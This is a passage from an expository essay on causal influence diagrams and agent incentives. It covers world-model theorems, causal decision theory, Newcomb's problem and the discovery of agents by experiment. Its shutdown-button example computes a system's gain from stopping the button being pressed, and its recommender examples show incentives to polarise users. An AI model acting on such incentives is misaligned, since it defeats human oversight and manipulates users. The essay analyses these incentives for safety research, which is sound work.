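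Everitt and colleagues' incentive analysis requires a causal diagram, and critics doubt that anyone can obtain one for a complicated environment. Richens and Everitt use the theorems to reply that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned a causal model, and that the analyst can elicit it. There are three limits on how much this helps.

The model recovered from watching a single decision consists of a graph and conditional probabilities. It is enough to answer every question about interventions, but not counterfactual questions. The two storm functions discussed earlier, which differ only in their counterfactuals, would lead to the same best choices under every shift. Counterfactual fairness and the size of a nested counterfactual can both depend on such a difference.

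The causal graph recovered from an agent with some regret may omit weak arrows, so an analyst using it could wrongly rule out an incentive, although the causal effect she overlooked would be small.

The theorems' most serious limit is that they assume the decision does not affect the environment, which rules out instrumental control incentives. They therefore cover Kim's party and the university's grade predictor, but not the recommender that polarises its users.

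### Agents that change their environment

Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption could be dropped, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. Matteo Ceriscioli and Karthika Mohan confirmed this in a 2025 NeurIPS paper that extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, instead study an agent that stays in one environment and must achieve many different goals there. The agent moves between a finite number of states by taking actions. They assume that it sees the current state, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A goal may be a sequence, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. The number of steps in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*.

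The agent doesn't have to be optimal. It only has to achieve every goal up to depth *n* with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. From its choices, an observer can then estimate the probability *P* that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof again relies on finding a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup with probability 0.3. To discover this number, an observer lets the robot choose between two goals: turn left and then succeed in at most *k* of its next ten attempts, or turn right and then succeed in more than *k*. The turn it makes reveals which outcome it treats as more likely. With *k* = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 0.38, so a perfect robot turns right. With *k* = 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it turns left. The switch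 comes at *k* = 3, the median number of successes. The observer subtracts a half and divides by ten to get an estimate of 0.25. With 100 attempts, the same method gives 0.295.

A robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate might switch at 2, 3 or 4, but more attempts make up for its mistakes. The error in the model is guaranteed to be at most about 0.2 with ten attempts and 0.02 with 1,000. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so 1,000 attempts means a depth of about 2,000. A robot that is unreliable but can pursue very long goals must therefore have an accurate model.

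Richens and colleagues prove, however, that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from the policy of an agent that cares only about the next step, even if the agent is optimal. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were, so the observed choices are always compatible with every possible value of those probabilities.

This is consistent with the result about Kim, who also makes a single choice, because her observer can change the environment and knows exactly how much each outcome is worth to her. The observer of a short-sighted robot sees it in one environment, pursuing goals that it either achieves or doesn't.

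A model that predicts the results of each action is also less than a full causal model. Suppose the environment's state includes two variables that change at the same moment, such as air pressure and a barometer reading. To plan its own actions, the agent needs the probability of each combined next state, but it would need to know which variable drives the other only if someone else intervened on one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

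### Randomised agents and partial observation

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent chooses without randomness and sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomisation weakens what the observer can infer, because an agent can hedge. A robot that tossed a coin to decide whether to turn left or right would achieve the either-or goal half the time, whatever the probability of grasping the cup. The best possible success rate is never above 1, so the coin-tosser always reaches at least half of it while its choices carry no information at all. Cifuentes accordingly requires δ to be less than one half, whereas any δ below 1 is enough for an agent that does not randomise. The error still shrinks to zero as the number of attempts *m* grows, with a bound of

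$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{m}} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the cup, with 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 0.020, compared with 0.015 for a robot that does not randomise.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals the agent must be able to pursue. The goal "at most three successes in ten, or more than three" covers 1,024 sequences of successes and failures. In the new version, each goal covers only two sequences, and the error falls faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

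### Does the agent use the model?

These proofs all show that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model. Richens and colleagues state explicitly that the proofs do not show that the agent plans with this model, or what the agent can be said to know. Kim might own a book that lists the best location for every shift, and look up the answer without thinking about the weather. An observer could still work out the chance of sun from the book.

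How much this matters depends on what the analyst wants to predict. The book and a Kim who reasons causally make the same choices under every shift in the set, so any prediction about those choices holds for both. They may differ if Kim acquires a new goal, because her causal model would let her work out what to do, as the third theorem shows, while the book has no entry for that goal. This difference could matter a lot for safety, because an agent that plans with its model can find untested ways of getting what it wants.

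Other researchers look for models inside systems rather than in their choices. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. This is better evidence that a system uses a model than its choices alone would be. But the representation describes the current position, not how actions change it. The interpretability tool is also trained to find the board, so it may supply part of the structure it detects, a problem that doesn't arise when the evidence is the agent's choices.

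Richens and colleagues tested their recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained each agent on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals of up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition. The method may therefore work on agents that are competent only on average.

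However, these agents had a model by construction, since each one estimated the probabilities from its experience and planned with the estimates. The algorithm had no access to those estimates, so the experiment shows that choices alone are enough to recover a model that an agent has. It does not address the more contested question of whether an agent trained without an explicit model also acquires one. The method can also miss knowledge. An agent that has an excellent model but plans badly will fail at many goals, and the theorem then gives no guarantee about what the observer can recover.

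Some systems predict well without capturing the mechanics behind what they predict. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues reported that a model they had trained on planetary orbits predicted the orbits accurately but did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to predict forces. Richens and Everitt cite a similar finding about AlphaFold. It predicts the shapes of proteins accurately, but according to researchers who studied such systems in 2022, it has not learned the physics of how proteins fold.

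These findings are consistent with the theorems, which do not apply to a system that is accurate only on data like its training data. The findings do show that high accuracy is weak evidence of a causal model. To apply the theorems to a real system, someone would have to show that its regret stays low under shifts to every variable that matters, including hidden ones, and nobody appears to have done so. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have a less complete model. They also leave out changes that add new variables to the environment or alter the agent's goal. An observer who does not know the goal, or who sees the agent in only one environment, can recover less of the causal model.

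Another difficulty with using the theorems to obtain a diagram is that an experimenter who can intervene on every variable could often find the causal structure directly, without an agent. Richens and Everitt answer with a case where the experimenter can change the variables but not see them. Suppose two diseases can be cured but not tested for, and a doctor decides which patients get a painkiller whose benefit depends on which of the diseases they have. By curing each disease in turn throughout a ward and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change, the experimenter can work out how common the diseases are and whether one causes the other.

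## Must the arrows be causal?

An analyst can often say which variables are relevant to which without knowing what causes what. Decision analysts built their diagrams on relevance, and *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* recalls that causal language was long "taboo" among them. Pearl wants every arrow to stand for a mechanism, and Everitt and colleagues want the same for every arrow except information links. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter ask for causal arrows only where a decision can have an effect.

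### Causes relative to a decision

Heckerman and Shachter set aside the question of what causation is and ask what people use the idea for. Someone who knows that smoking causes cancer knows that the link will hold if she changes her smoking. They build on Leonard Savage's theory of decisions, in which the state of the world and the decision maker's choice together determine every outcome. A variable is **responsive** to a decision if, in at least one state that she thinks possible, it would turn out differently for different choices. (A response incentive runs the other way, from a variable to the decision.)

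An outcome can be responsive to a decision even when the decision is not relevant to its probability. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* (Heckerman and Shachter, 1995) gives the example of someone betting on a fair coin. Her chance of winning is one half whether she bets heads or tails, so a relevance diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from her bet to winning. But however the coin lands, one bet wins and the other loses, so winning is responsive to her bet.

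They then define causes relative to a set of decisions. Variables are the causes of *x* if no choice can change *x* while they keep the same values, and no smaller set of variables has this property. Whether gender causes breast cancer therefore depends on which decision is considered. Someone may believe that changing a child's chromosomes at conception would alter the risk, while a sex-change operation at birth would not.

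Pearl starts from the idea of an intervention on a single variable. One objection is that recognising such an intervention already requires causal knowledge. Suppose we want to know whether feeling wealthy makes a person happy, so we give him a large sum and tell him that it is stolen. We have changed only his wealth if he doesn't care where money comes from, but if he does care, we have also changed his happiness directly.

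### Howard canonical form

In 1994 Heckerman and Shachter defined "causal influence diagram" more weakly than Everitt and colleagues do. They required only that no decision can change a variable once the variables pointing into it have fixed values. This requirement does not restrict arrows between variables that no decision affects.

**Howard canonical form**, named after Ronald Howard, also requires every variable that a decision can change to be a deterministic function of the variables pointing into it. To meet this condition, the analyst moves the uncertainty into new nodes that the decision cannot change.

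Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to quit. She has an 11% chance of lung cancer if she continues and a 1% chance if she quits. In canonical form, a new node records which of four types of person she is, and her type and her choice together determine whether she gets cancer. Two different sets of probabilities for the types fit the same two risks:

| Type | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
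| Cancer only if she smokes | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Cancer either way | 0.01 | 0 |
| Cancer only if she quits | 0 | 0.01 |
| No cancer either way | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Decision analysts cannot calculate the value of information about anything downstream of the smoker's choice, such as her cancer. They can calculate it for the new node, her type, because her type is not downstream. If smoking is worth 5 to her and cancer is worth −100, continuing is worth 5 − 11 = −6 and quitting is worth −1, so she should quit. If she knew her type, she would quit only if smoking would give her cancer and quitting would not. With the first set of probabilities, her expected utility would rise from −1 to 3.5, so the information is worth 4.5. This is an upper limit on what she should pay for a test of how susceptible her lungs are to smoke.

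With the second set, the information is worth 5.45. She cannot learn which figure is right from any study of smokers and quitters, because nobody both continues and quits. She has to judge three probabilities instead of two, and the number grows quickly. If an outcome has *c* possible values and the decision has *a* options, there can be as many as *c*ᵃ types.

Heckerman and Shachter accept that such statements cannot be verified by observation, but say that in their experience decision makers are comfortable judging simple ones, such as "this will turn out the same whatever I choose."

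### Dawid's intervention nodes

In 2000 Philip Dawid argued that causal inference should do without counterfactuals. He objected to what he called fatalism, the assumption that each person already has a fixed outcome for every treatment she might receive. The smoker can choose well without this assumption, since the values −6 and −1 depend only on the two risks.

In his 2002 paper, Dawid, like Pearl, gives each possible intervention its own node, with an arrow to the variable it sets. If the node for intervening on smoking has no arrow to cancer, then once we know whether a person smokes, their risk of cancer doesn't depend on whether someone intervened. This is an ordinary conditional independence, which a trial can test. Dawid preferred these diagrams, which make claims only about probabilities under each intervention, to the functional influence diagrams he described in the same paper.

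Heckerman and Shachter accept counterfactuals, but the only causal knowledge they require is of the effects of the available decisions. Dawid requires the effects of every intervention in his diagram but makes no claims about what would have happened to the same person under a different intervention.

### Two diagrams of the recommender

In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues test the weaker kind of diagram by drawing one situation in two ways. A variable *X* affects the utility, but only one diagram has an arrow showing this. Both diagrams give the same joint probabilities under every policy, and both meet the conditions that Heckerman and Shachter set in 1994 and 1995.

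In a numerical example with the polarising recommender, half of the users are susceptible, and political posts polarise exactly those users. As before, a political post earns 0.8 clicks from a polarised user and 0.4 from anyone else, and an apolitical post earns 0.5.

A rival diagram has an arrow from susceptibility to clicks but none from opinions to clicks. Here, susceptible users like political posts from the start, and their change of opinion doesn't affect their clicks. The two diagrams make the same predictions for every user and every post, because the users who become polarised are the susceptible ones. Both are in canonical form, since susceptibility and the choice of post determine opinions and the rate of clicks.

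| | Opinions affect clicks | Only susceptibility and posts affect clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks per political post | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clicks per apolitical post | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of knowing who is susceptible | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Value of control over opinions | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clicks per political post, with opinions as apolitical posts would leave them | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinions | Yes | No |

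If opinions do affect clicks, an analyst who uses the rival diagram will conclude that the system gains nothing by changing them.

The ambiguity does not depend on these numbers. In canonical form, opinions are a function of the post and the user's susceptibility. An analyst can substitute that function into the function for clicks, so that clicks depend directly on the post and susceptibility. She can then delete the arrow from opinions to clicks. She can do this for any variable between a decision and a utility node.

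Heckerman and Shachter can reply that their diagram is meant to be right only about the decision it contains, the choice of post, and that both diagrams are right about that. Suppose we add a second decision, whether to broadcast a debate that polarises everyone. After the debate, political posts earn 0.8 if opinions affect clicks and still earn 0.6 if they don't. Heckerman and Shachter prove that if a diagram meets their condition, has no superfluous arrows, and contains a decision to set each chance variable that has outgoing arrows, then every arrow into a chance variable is causal. When every variable has such a decision, the functions in canonical form become Pearl's equations.

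The warning about stolen money also applies to this test. A debate might make people both more polarised and more interested in politics, so clicks could rise even if opinions had no effect on clicks.

### The arrows before the decision

Everitt and colleagues also give an example in which the two diagrams differ only upstream of the decision. One variable affects another, which the agent observes, and the arrow between them is reversed in one of the diagrams.

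Suppose an AI system has a shutdown button. Pressing it sends a signal, and the system reads the signal before deciding whether to stop. Someone presses the button on 20% of days. The system's reward is 1 for continuing without a signal, 0.5 for stopping after a signal, and 0 otherwise. The best policy is to stop exactly when the signal arrives, which earns 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 on average.

In the rival diagram, the signal arrives at random on 20% of days and makes the button go down. The records are the same, since the button is down exactly when there is a signal. Observing the signal is worth 0.1 in both diagrams, because without it the system would always continue and earn 0.8. But the diagrams disagree about the button:

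- **Response incentive.** With the correct arrow, pressing the button makes an optimal system stop. With the reversed arrow, pressing the button changes nothing.
- **Value of control.** With the correct arrow, the system would earn 1 if it could keep the button from ever being pressed, a gain of 0.1. With the reversed arrow, controlling the button is worth nothing.

The rival diagram passes Heckerman and Shachter's test because the system's decision affects neither the button nor the signal. They deliberately do not require such arrows to be causal, arguing that "unless we can intervene, recognition of causality has no benefit". This is reasonable advice for the decision maker, since the system can choose well without knowing whether the button controls the signal, as Kim can without knowing whether the barometer controls the pressure. But the designer is predicting the system's behaviour,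 and she can press the button. If she draws her own possible actions as decisions alongside the system's, Heckerman and Shachter's method requires her to draw this arrow correctly as well.

So the weaker test fails in both examples because the analyst has considered only the agent's decisions. Decision analysts have since moved closer to Pearl's view on questions about other people's choices. In *Why did they do that?*, a reply to Pearl, researchers at Stanford and Amazon agree that explaining someone's choice requires knowing how that person thought about the causal consequences of their options.

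### What experiments leave open

Dawid's objection still applies to the full causal diagrams. Response incentives and instrumental control incentives both depend on comparing what happened with what would have happened to the same person, and experiments do not always settle such comparisons.

In the example of the university that predicts grades from applicants' schools, suppose that half of the applicants of each race attend school A. Perhaps each applicant would have attended the same school whatever her race, or perhaps each would have attended the other school if her race had been different. Race has a response incentive only in the second case. Yet even if someone could assign race at random, the results would not distinguish the two cases, because half of each group would attend school A in both.

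Exact balance like this must be rare. In the earlier version of the example, 80% of applicants of one race and 40% of the other attended school A. Those figures imply that for between 40% and 80% of applicants, race affects which school they attend. An experiment could therefore show that there is a response incentive, but not how many applicants it affects.

Instrumental control incentives raise the same difficulty when the decision affects something that influences both the protected variable and the utility. Suppose half of a recommender's users stay on the site for a long time, whichever posts it shows. Those who stay read the comments and become polarised. A political post gets an average of 0.9 clicks from each user who stays and is polarised, and 0.5 from everyone else. An apolitical post gets 0.1 fewer in each case. The system shows political posts and gets an average of 0.7 clicks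 per user.

If the same users would stay for either kind of post, giving each user the opinion they would have had after apolitical posts changes nothing, so opinions have no instrumental control incentive. If apolitical posts would keep the other half of the users instead, the same substitution gives moderate opinions to those who stay and polarised opinions to those who leave. Clicks then fall to 0.5, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinions. An experiment that sets posts, time on the site or opinions, separately or together, gives the same averages in both cases.

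| Concept | What the arrows must mean | Can experiments check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Relevance, if the analyst knows what is downstream of the decision | Yes |
| Value of control | Effects of interventions | Yes |
| Response incentive | What would have happened to the same case | Partly |
| Instrumental control incentive | What would have happened to the same case | Partly |

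Value of information and value of control therefore need only interventions. Losing the other two matters more for some uses than for others. The two versions of the recommender show the same posts and earn the same clicks under every experiment, so we can forecast the system's behaviour equally well without telling them apart. The loss does matter for fairness, because an applicant may reasonably care whether *she* would have received a different prediction, and we cannot learn that from group averages.

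### Building the utility nodes from causes

These disputes concern arrows between chance variables and the arrows from them to a given utility. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, published in July 2026, argues that causal structure should also determine how the utility divides into parts. It defines the value of *x* given *y* as the amount that *x* adds once *y* is in place:

$$u(x \mid y) = u(x, y) - u(y)$$

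The condition is that, once we know a variable's direct effects, its contribution to the total may still depend on its own causes but not on anything else in the graph.

In the paper's example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms and cause an adverse reaction. A risk factor also causes adverse reactions. If we already know whether her symptoms will ease and whether she will react badly, the risk factor has no further bearing on the value of giving her the drug. If the risk factor turns out to have no effect on the reaction, it has no bearing on that value at all.

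To draw the diagram, the analyst decides which variables matter in themselves, gives each one its own utility node, and draws arrows to that node from the variable and its direct effects. Symptom relief affects the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare, so three arrows point to its utility node.

A relevance diagram cannot support this procedure. Suppose a gene causes both the risk factor and the adverse reaction, and neither affects the other. The risk factor still helps a doctor predict the reaction, so a relevance diagram that omits the gene may have the same arrow as before. But under the condition, the risk factor no longer affects the value of the drug.

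The procedure needs a graph that includes every shared effect of its variables. If the adverse reaction were missing, the risk factor would seem to change the value of the drug for no reason. The condition is also a standard for rational preferences, so an analyst cannot use it to determine what a trained system values. For example, engineers can reward a recommender for clicks whether or not the clicks benefit anyone.

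### What a designer can check

A designer who only wants to decide which inputs to give a system can use arrows that show relevance rather than causation, provided she knows what the system's decision affects. If she wants to know what the system would gain by controlling something, or how it would react to a change, she needs arrows that still hold when that change happens. She can list the changes she has in mind, such as pressing the button, replacing the model that predicts clicks, or an election that shifts users' opinions, and test the arrows her conclusion depends on for each one. She does not need a causal explanation for the other correlations in the diagram.

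When the variables are inside software, she can also check counterfactuals by rerunning the program with the same noise, but she cannot do this with users. She can instead polarise some of them by another route, in a simulation or a small trial with their consent, and see whether political posts then get 0.8 clicks or 0.6. If they get 0.8, and the change affected only the users' opinions, the diagram needs the arrow.

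## Can decisions be found by experiment instead of being drawn in?

A designer who polarises a few users to test an arrow in the diagram assumes that the choice of post is a decision and that clicks are its utility. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes identifying decisions and utilities by experiment. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

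A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, since it would not grow if the pipe were wider. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a system is an agent if stating its objective gives a shorter description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition considers only what the system actually does, so it may count the rock as an agent. It also cannot identify an agent that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as possible.

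### Nodes for the rules

To apply the definition, an experimenter has to change the rules by which the world responds to an action. A **mechanised causal graph** therefore gives each variable a mechanism node, which represents the rule that generates the variable. Hammond and colleagues added these nodes to games whose players were already known, while Kenton and colleagues add them to graphs in which nobody has yet identified the players.

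In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice *D*, its new position *X* and whether it gets the cheese, *U*. Their mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing *D̃*, the iciness *X̃* (*p*) and the distribution of the cheese's location *Ũ* (*q*).

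Pushing the mouse to the right in one trial sets *X* and gives the mouse no chance to adapt, whereas changing the ice in every trial sets *X̃*, and the mouse can learn about the change and adopt a new rule. Arrows can therefore run from one mechanism to another. These arrows can form a loop, since two players may each adapt to the other's rule.

### Finding the mouse's decision

The procedure begins by finding the arrows. To learn whether one variable affects another, the experimenter holds all the others fixed, varies the first and checks whether the second changes. For the mouse, this gives *D* → *X* → *U*, and an arrow from each mechanism to its own variable.

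She then looks for arrows between mechanisms. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. These are the experiments she needs:

| Experiment | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | 0.70 | 0.30 | Goes right |
| More ice: *p* = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |
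| Cheese moved: *q* = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Goes left |
| Cheese half the time, wherever the mouse ends up | 0.50 | 0.50 | Ignores changes in *p* |
| Mouse slides to the right, whatever it chooses | *q* | *q* | Ignores changes in *q* |

The second and third rows show that the mouse's rule responds to the ice and to the cheese, so the graph has arrows *X̃* → *D̃* and *Ũ* → *D̃*. A smaller change might not have altered the rule. With *q* = 0.6, for example, going right is still better, by 0.55 to 0.45, so the experimenter has to try a wide range of values.

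Next she finds out which of these responses concern something the mouse values for itself. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow from one mechanism to another **terminal** if it passes two tests:

- The response continues when the variable that the mouse is responding to no longer affects anything else.
- The response stops when the mouse's choice no longer affects anything.

The response to the ice fails the first test because the mouse stops responding to the ice in the fourth row, where its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The response to the cheese passes both tests. Getting the cheese affects nothing else in the graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location in the fifth row, where its choice has no effect.

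A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Every other variable is a chance node. The procedure classifies *D* as a decision, *U* as its utility and *X* as a chance node, which gives the influence diagram an analyst would have drawn. It also distinguishes the cheese, which the mouse is after, from the right-hand square, which is only a means of getting it.

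### What the experimenter needs

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. In practice, these come to the following requirements:

- The experimenter has a list of variables, and knows how to measure and set each one and its mechanism.
- She can replace any mechanism with any deterministic rule.
- Every agent finds out about each change and then does the best it can. If two rules are equally good, it always picks the same one, since otherwise a random switch would look like a response.
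- Only decisions adapt for the sake of something downstream.
- Each agent's decisions can affect its own utility, and separate agents have separate utilities.

For a recommender, an experimenter would have to change how users' opinions respond to posts, retrain the system, and repeat this for every other mechanism. That is feasible in a simulation but hardly with real users. Kenton and colleagues also suggest using thought experiments to check a diagram that someone has drawn.

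The last requirement fails in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot and a human share a utility that only the human knows. The procedure gives all the decisions to a single agent.

### Systems frozen after training

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns it on whenever the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a policy frozen after training is generally not one.

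If we freeze the mouse's rule at "go right", the second and third experiments have no effect, so the procedure finds no arrows between mechanisms and returns three chance nodes. The mouse still behaves as before in its original world.

This suits incentive analysis, which predicts what training will produce. It is less helpful for judging whether a deployed system is dangerous, because the deployed system is usually a frozen policy, and a harmful policy does the same damage in a familiar environment whether or not it would adapt to another. Kenton and colleagues answer that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, so someone looking for goals should include that process in the analysis.

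Some frozen systems could still pass, because a system that reads a description of its situation may adapt to a change in the rules without retraining, as a person does when told of one. Richens and Everitt's theorems are about systems that adapt in this way. The result of the experiment therefore depends on how the experimenter informs the system, and a capable system might fail only because it had no information about the change.

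### Checking diagrams that people have drawn

Everitt and colleagues redesigned a recommender to earn its reward from predicted clicks, and in their diagram it has no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. Kenton and colleagues ask where the prediction model came from. If engineers fitted it to data on past users, a change in how posts affect opinions would change the predictions, and retraining would then change which posts the recommender chooses.

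The mechanised graph therefore has a path from the mechanism for influenced opinions, through the mechanism for predicted clicks, to the system's rule. The ordinary diagram is the same whether or not that path exists. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analysts can trust the incentive tests on an ordinary diagram only when no mechanisms except decision rules depend on other mechanisms. This restriction matters in practice because engineers routinely fit reward models to data on the people the system will influence.

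The procedure also helps decide where to draw the agent, the difficulty that Carey raised with Q-learning. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. An analyst who draws only the critic as an agent finds no instrumental control incentive on the next state or the reward, although the whole system steers towards reward. The experiments reveal two agents, because the actor adapts to the critic's predictions and the critic adapts to the actual rewards. The tests for a single agent do not apply to the resulting two-agent diagram.

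If the only variables listed are the action, the next state and the reward, the procedure finds one agent, which has an instrumental control incentive on the next state. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) argue that this one-agent diagram is a valid abstraction of the two-agent diagram. They use causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse causal model faithfully represents a detailed one.

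The paper also points out that any variable counts as an agent with a constant utility, because every choice is then optimal. It calls an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which excludes objects such as a rock.

### Newcomb's problem

The procedure misses agents that can affect their utility only through other people's expectations. Suppose a waiter's hard work earns enough extra tips to be worth the trouble only when the menu is good. The cook's pay depends on his effort but not directly on her menu. The waiter decides how hard to work before seeing the menu, but he knows what the cook usually serves. Her choice on any one evening cannot affect her pay that evening, so the procedure makes it a chance node. Yet her habits affect her pay, because the waiter adapts to them. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents would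 learn to use this kind of influence.

Philosophers have argued about **Newcomb's problem**, a purer case, since Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

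If she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, her expected payoffs are

$$\text{one box: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$\text{two boxes: } 0.99 \times 1{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

But the predictor has already either filled the box or left it empty, so her choice now does not change the probability *r* that it is full. Taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000*r*, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000*r* + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever *r* is.

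MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw Newcomb's problem with a decision *D*, a prediction *P* and the money *U*, which depends on both. Neither *D* nor *P* causes the other, but the predictor's forecast depends on the player's decision rule, so the graph has an arrow from the mechanism of *D* to that of *P* (*D̃* → *P̃*). The rival decision theories correspond to different calculations on this graph.

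Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision, using E[*U* | *D* = *d*]. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who follows it takes one box, because her decision is evidence of her decision rule, and her rule is evidence of the likely prediction.

**Causal decision theory** evaluates each decision *d* by its expected utility under intervention, E[*U* | do(*D* = *d*)]. In Newcomb's problem, the intervention cuts the arrow from the agent's rule to her decision, so the decision gives no evidence about the prediction, and she takes both boxes.

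Functional decision theory intervenes on the decision rule, using E[*U* | do(*D̃* = *d̃*)]. Changing the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so the agent takes one box.

The theories divide differently if both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that she will take one box *on seeing it*. Once she sees the million, she should take both boxes according to both evidential and causal decision theory, for $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. But the predictor seldom gives the million to a player who would then take both boxes, so she can expect only $11,000. A player whose rule is to take one box if the million is there, and both if it isn't, can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory **updateless** if, under it, the agent chooses a rule without conditioning on what she has observed.

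If the predictor simply forecast what she would do, she could adopt the rule "take one box only if the million is missing" and make every forecast wrong. The graph would also contain a loop from the prediction to the decision and back. Letting the prediction depend on her rule rather than her decision removes the loop.

A further distinction concerns what it means to intervene on a rule. With two robots that run the same program, the intervention might change how the program runs in one robot, or it might change what the program does wherever it runs. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adopts the second reading, in which the agent sets a logical fact about its decision function where causal decision theory sets a physical one. MacDermott and colleagues combine these distinctions into six theories:

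| Theory | Expected utility | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E[*U* \| *D*, observations] | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | E[*U* \| do(*D*), observations] | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | E[*U* \| do(*D*), observations], logical | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E[*U* \| *D̃*] | One box | One box | Cooperate |
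| Updateless causal | E[*U* \| do(*D̃*)] | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | E[*U* \| do(*D̃*)], logical | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The theories also need different evidence. An evidential reasoner can observe how similar agents fared in the same problem. A causal reasoner needs a trial that assigns actions at random in a way the predictor could not foresee, and an updateless causal reasoner needs a trial that assigns rules instead of actions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to run a trial for functional decision theory, because no experimenter can change the logical fact of what a program outputs everywhere it runs.

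Even the predictor's 99% record does not show what would happen if we intervened on the player's decision theory. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) distinguishes a predictor that relies on facts such as age and education from one that can also measure eye movements or brain activity. Changing her decision theory does not change a player's age, so if the predictor used only such background facts, its forecast would stay the same when she switched to taking one box, and she would lose $1,000. If it also read her brain activity, the switch could change the forecast. Which theory does better therefore depends on how large a causal effect the player's decision theory has on the prediction.

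The choice of decision theory also matters for incentive analysis. MacDermott and colleagues note that earlier work assumed causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, no path runs from the player's decision to the prediction, so an ordinary diagram shows no instrumental control incentive on the prediction. But an agent that chooses its decision rule may still have a strong reason to influence it. MacDermott and colleagues expect AI systems to meet such cases more often than people do, because others can copy or inspect a system's code.

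### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a number for how well the hypothesis "this variable is optimising *U*" predicts a system's behaviour. This measure applies to an ordinary causal graph, without mechanism nodes.

For a given utility function, they first consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the hypothesis assumes nothing beyond that level of success. These policies form a set Π, which ranges from very good through random to very bad. The score of the actual policy π is

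$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} E_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}(D)) - \log \frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

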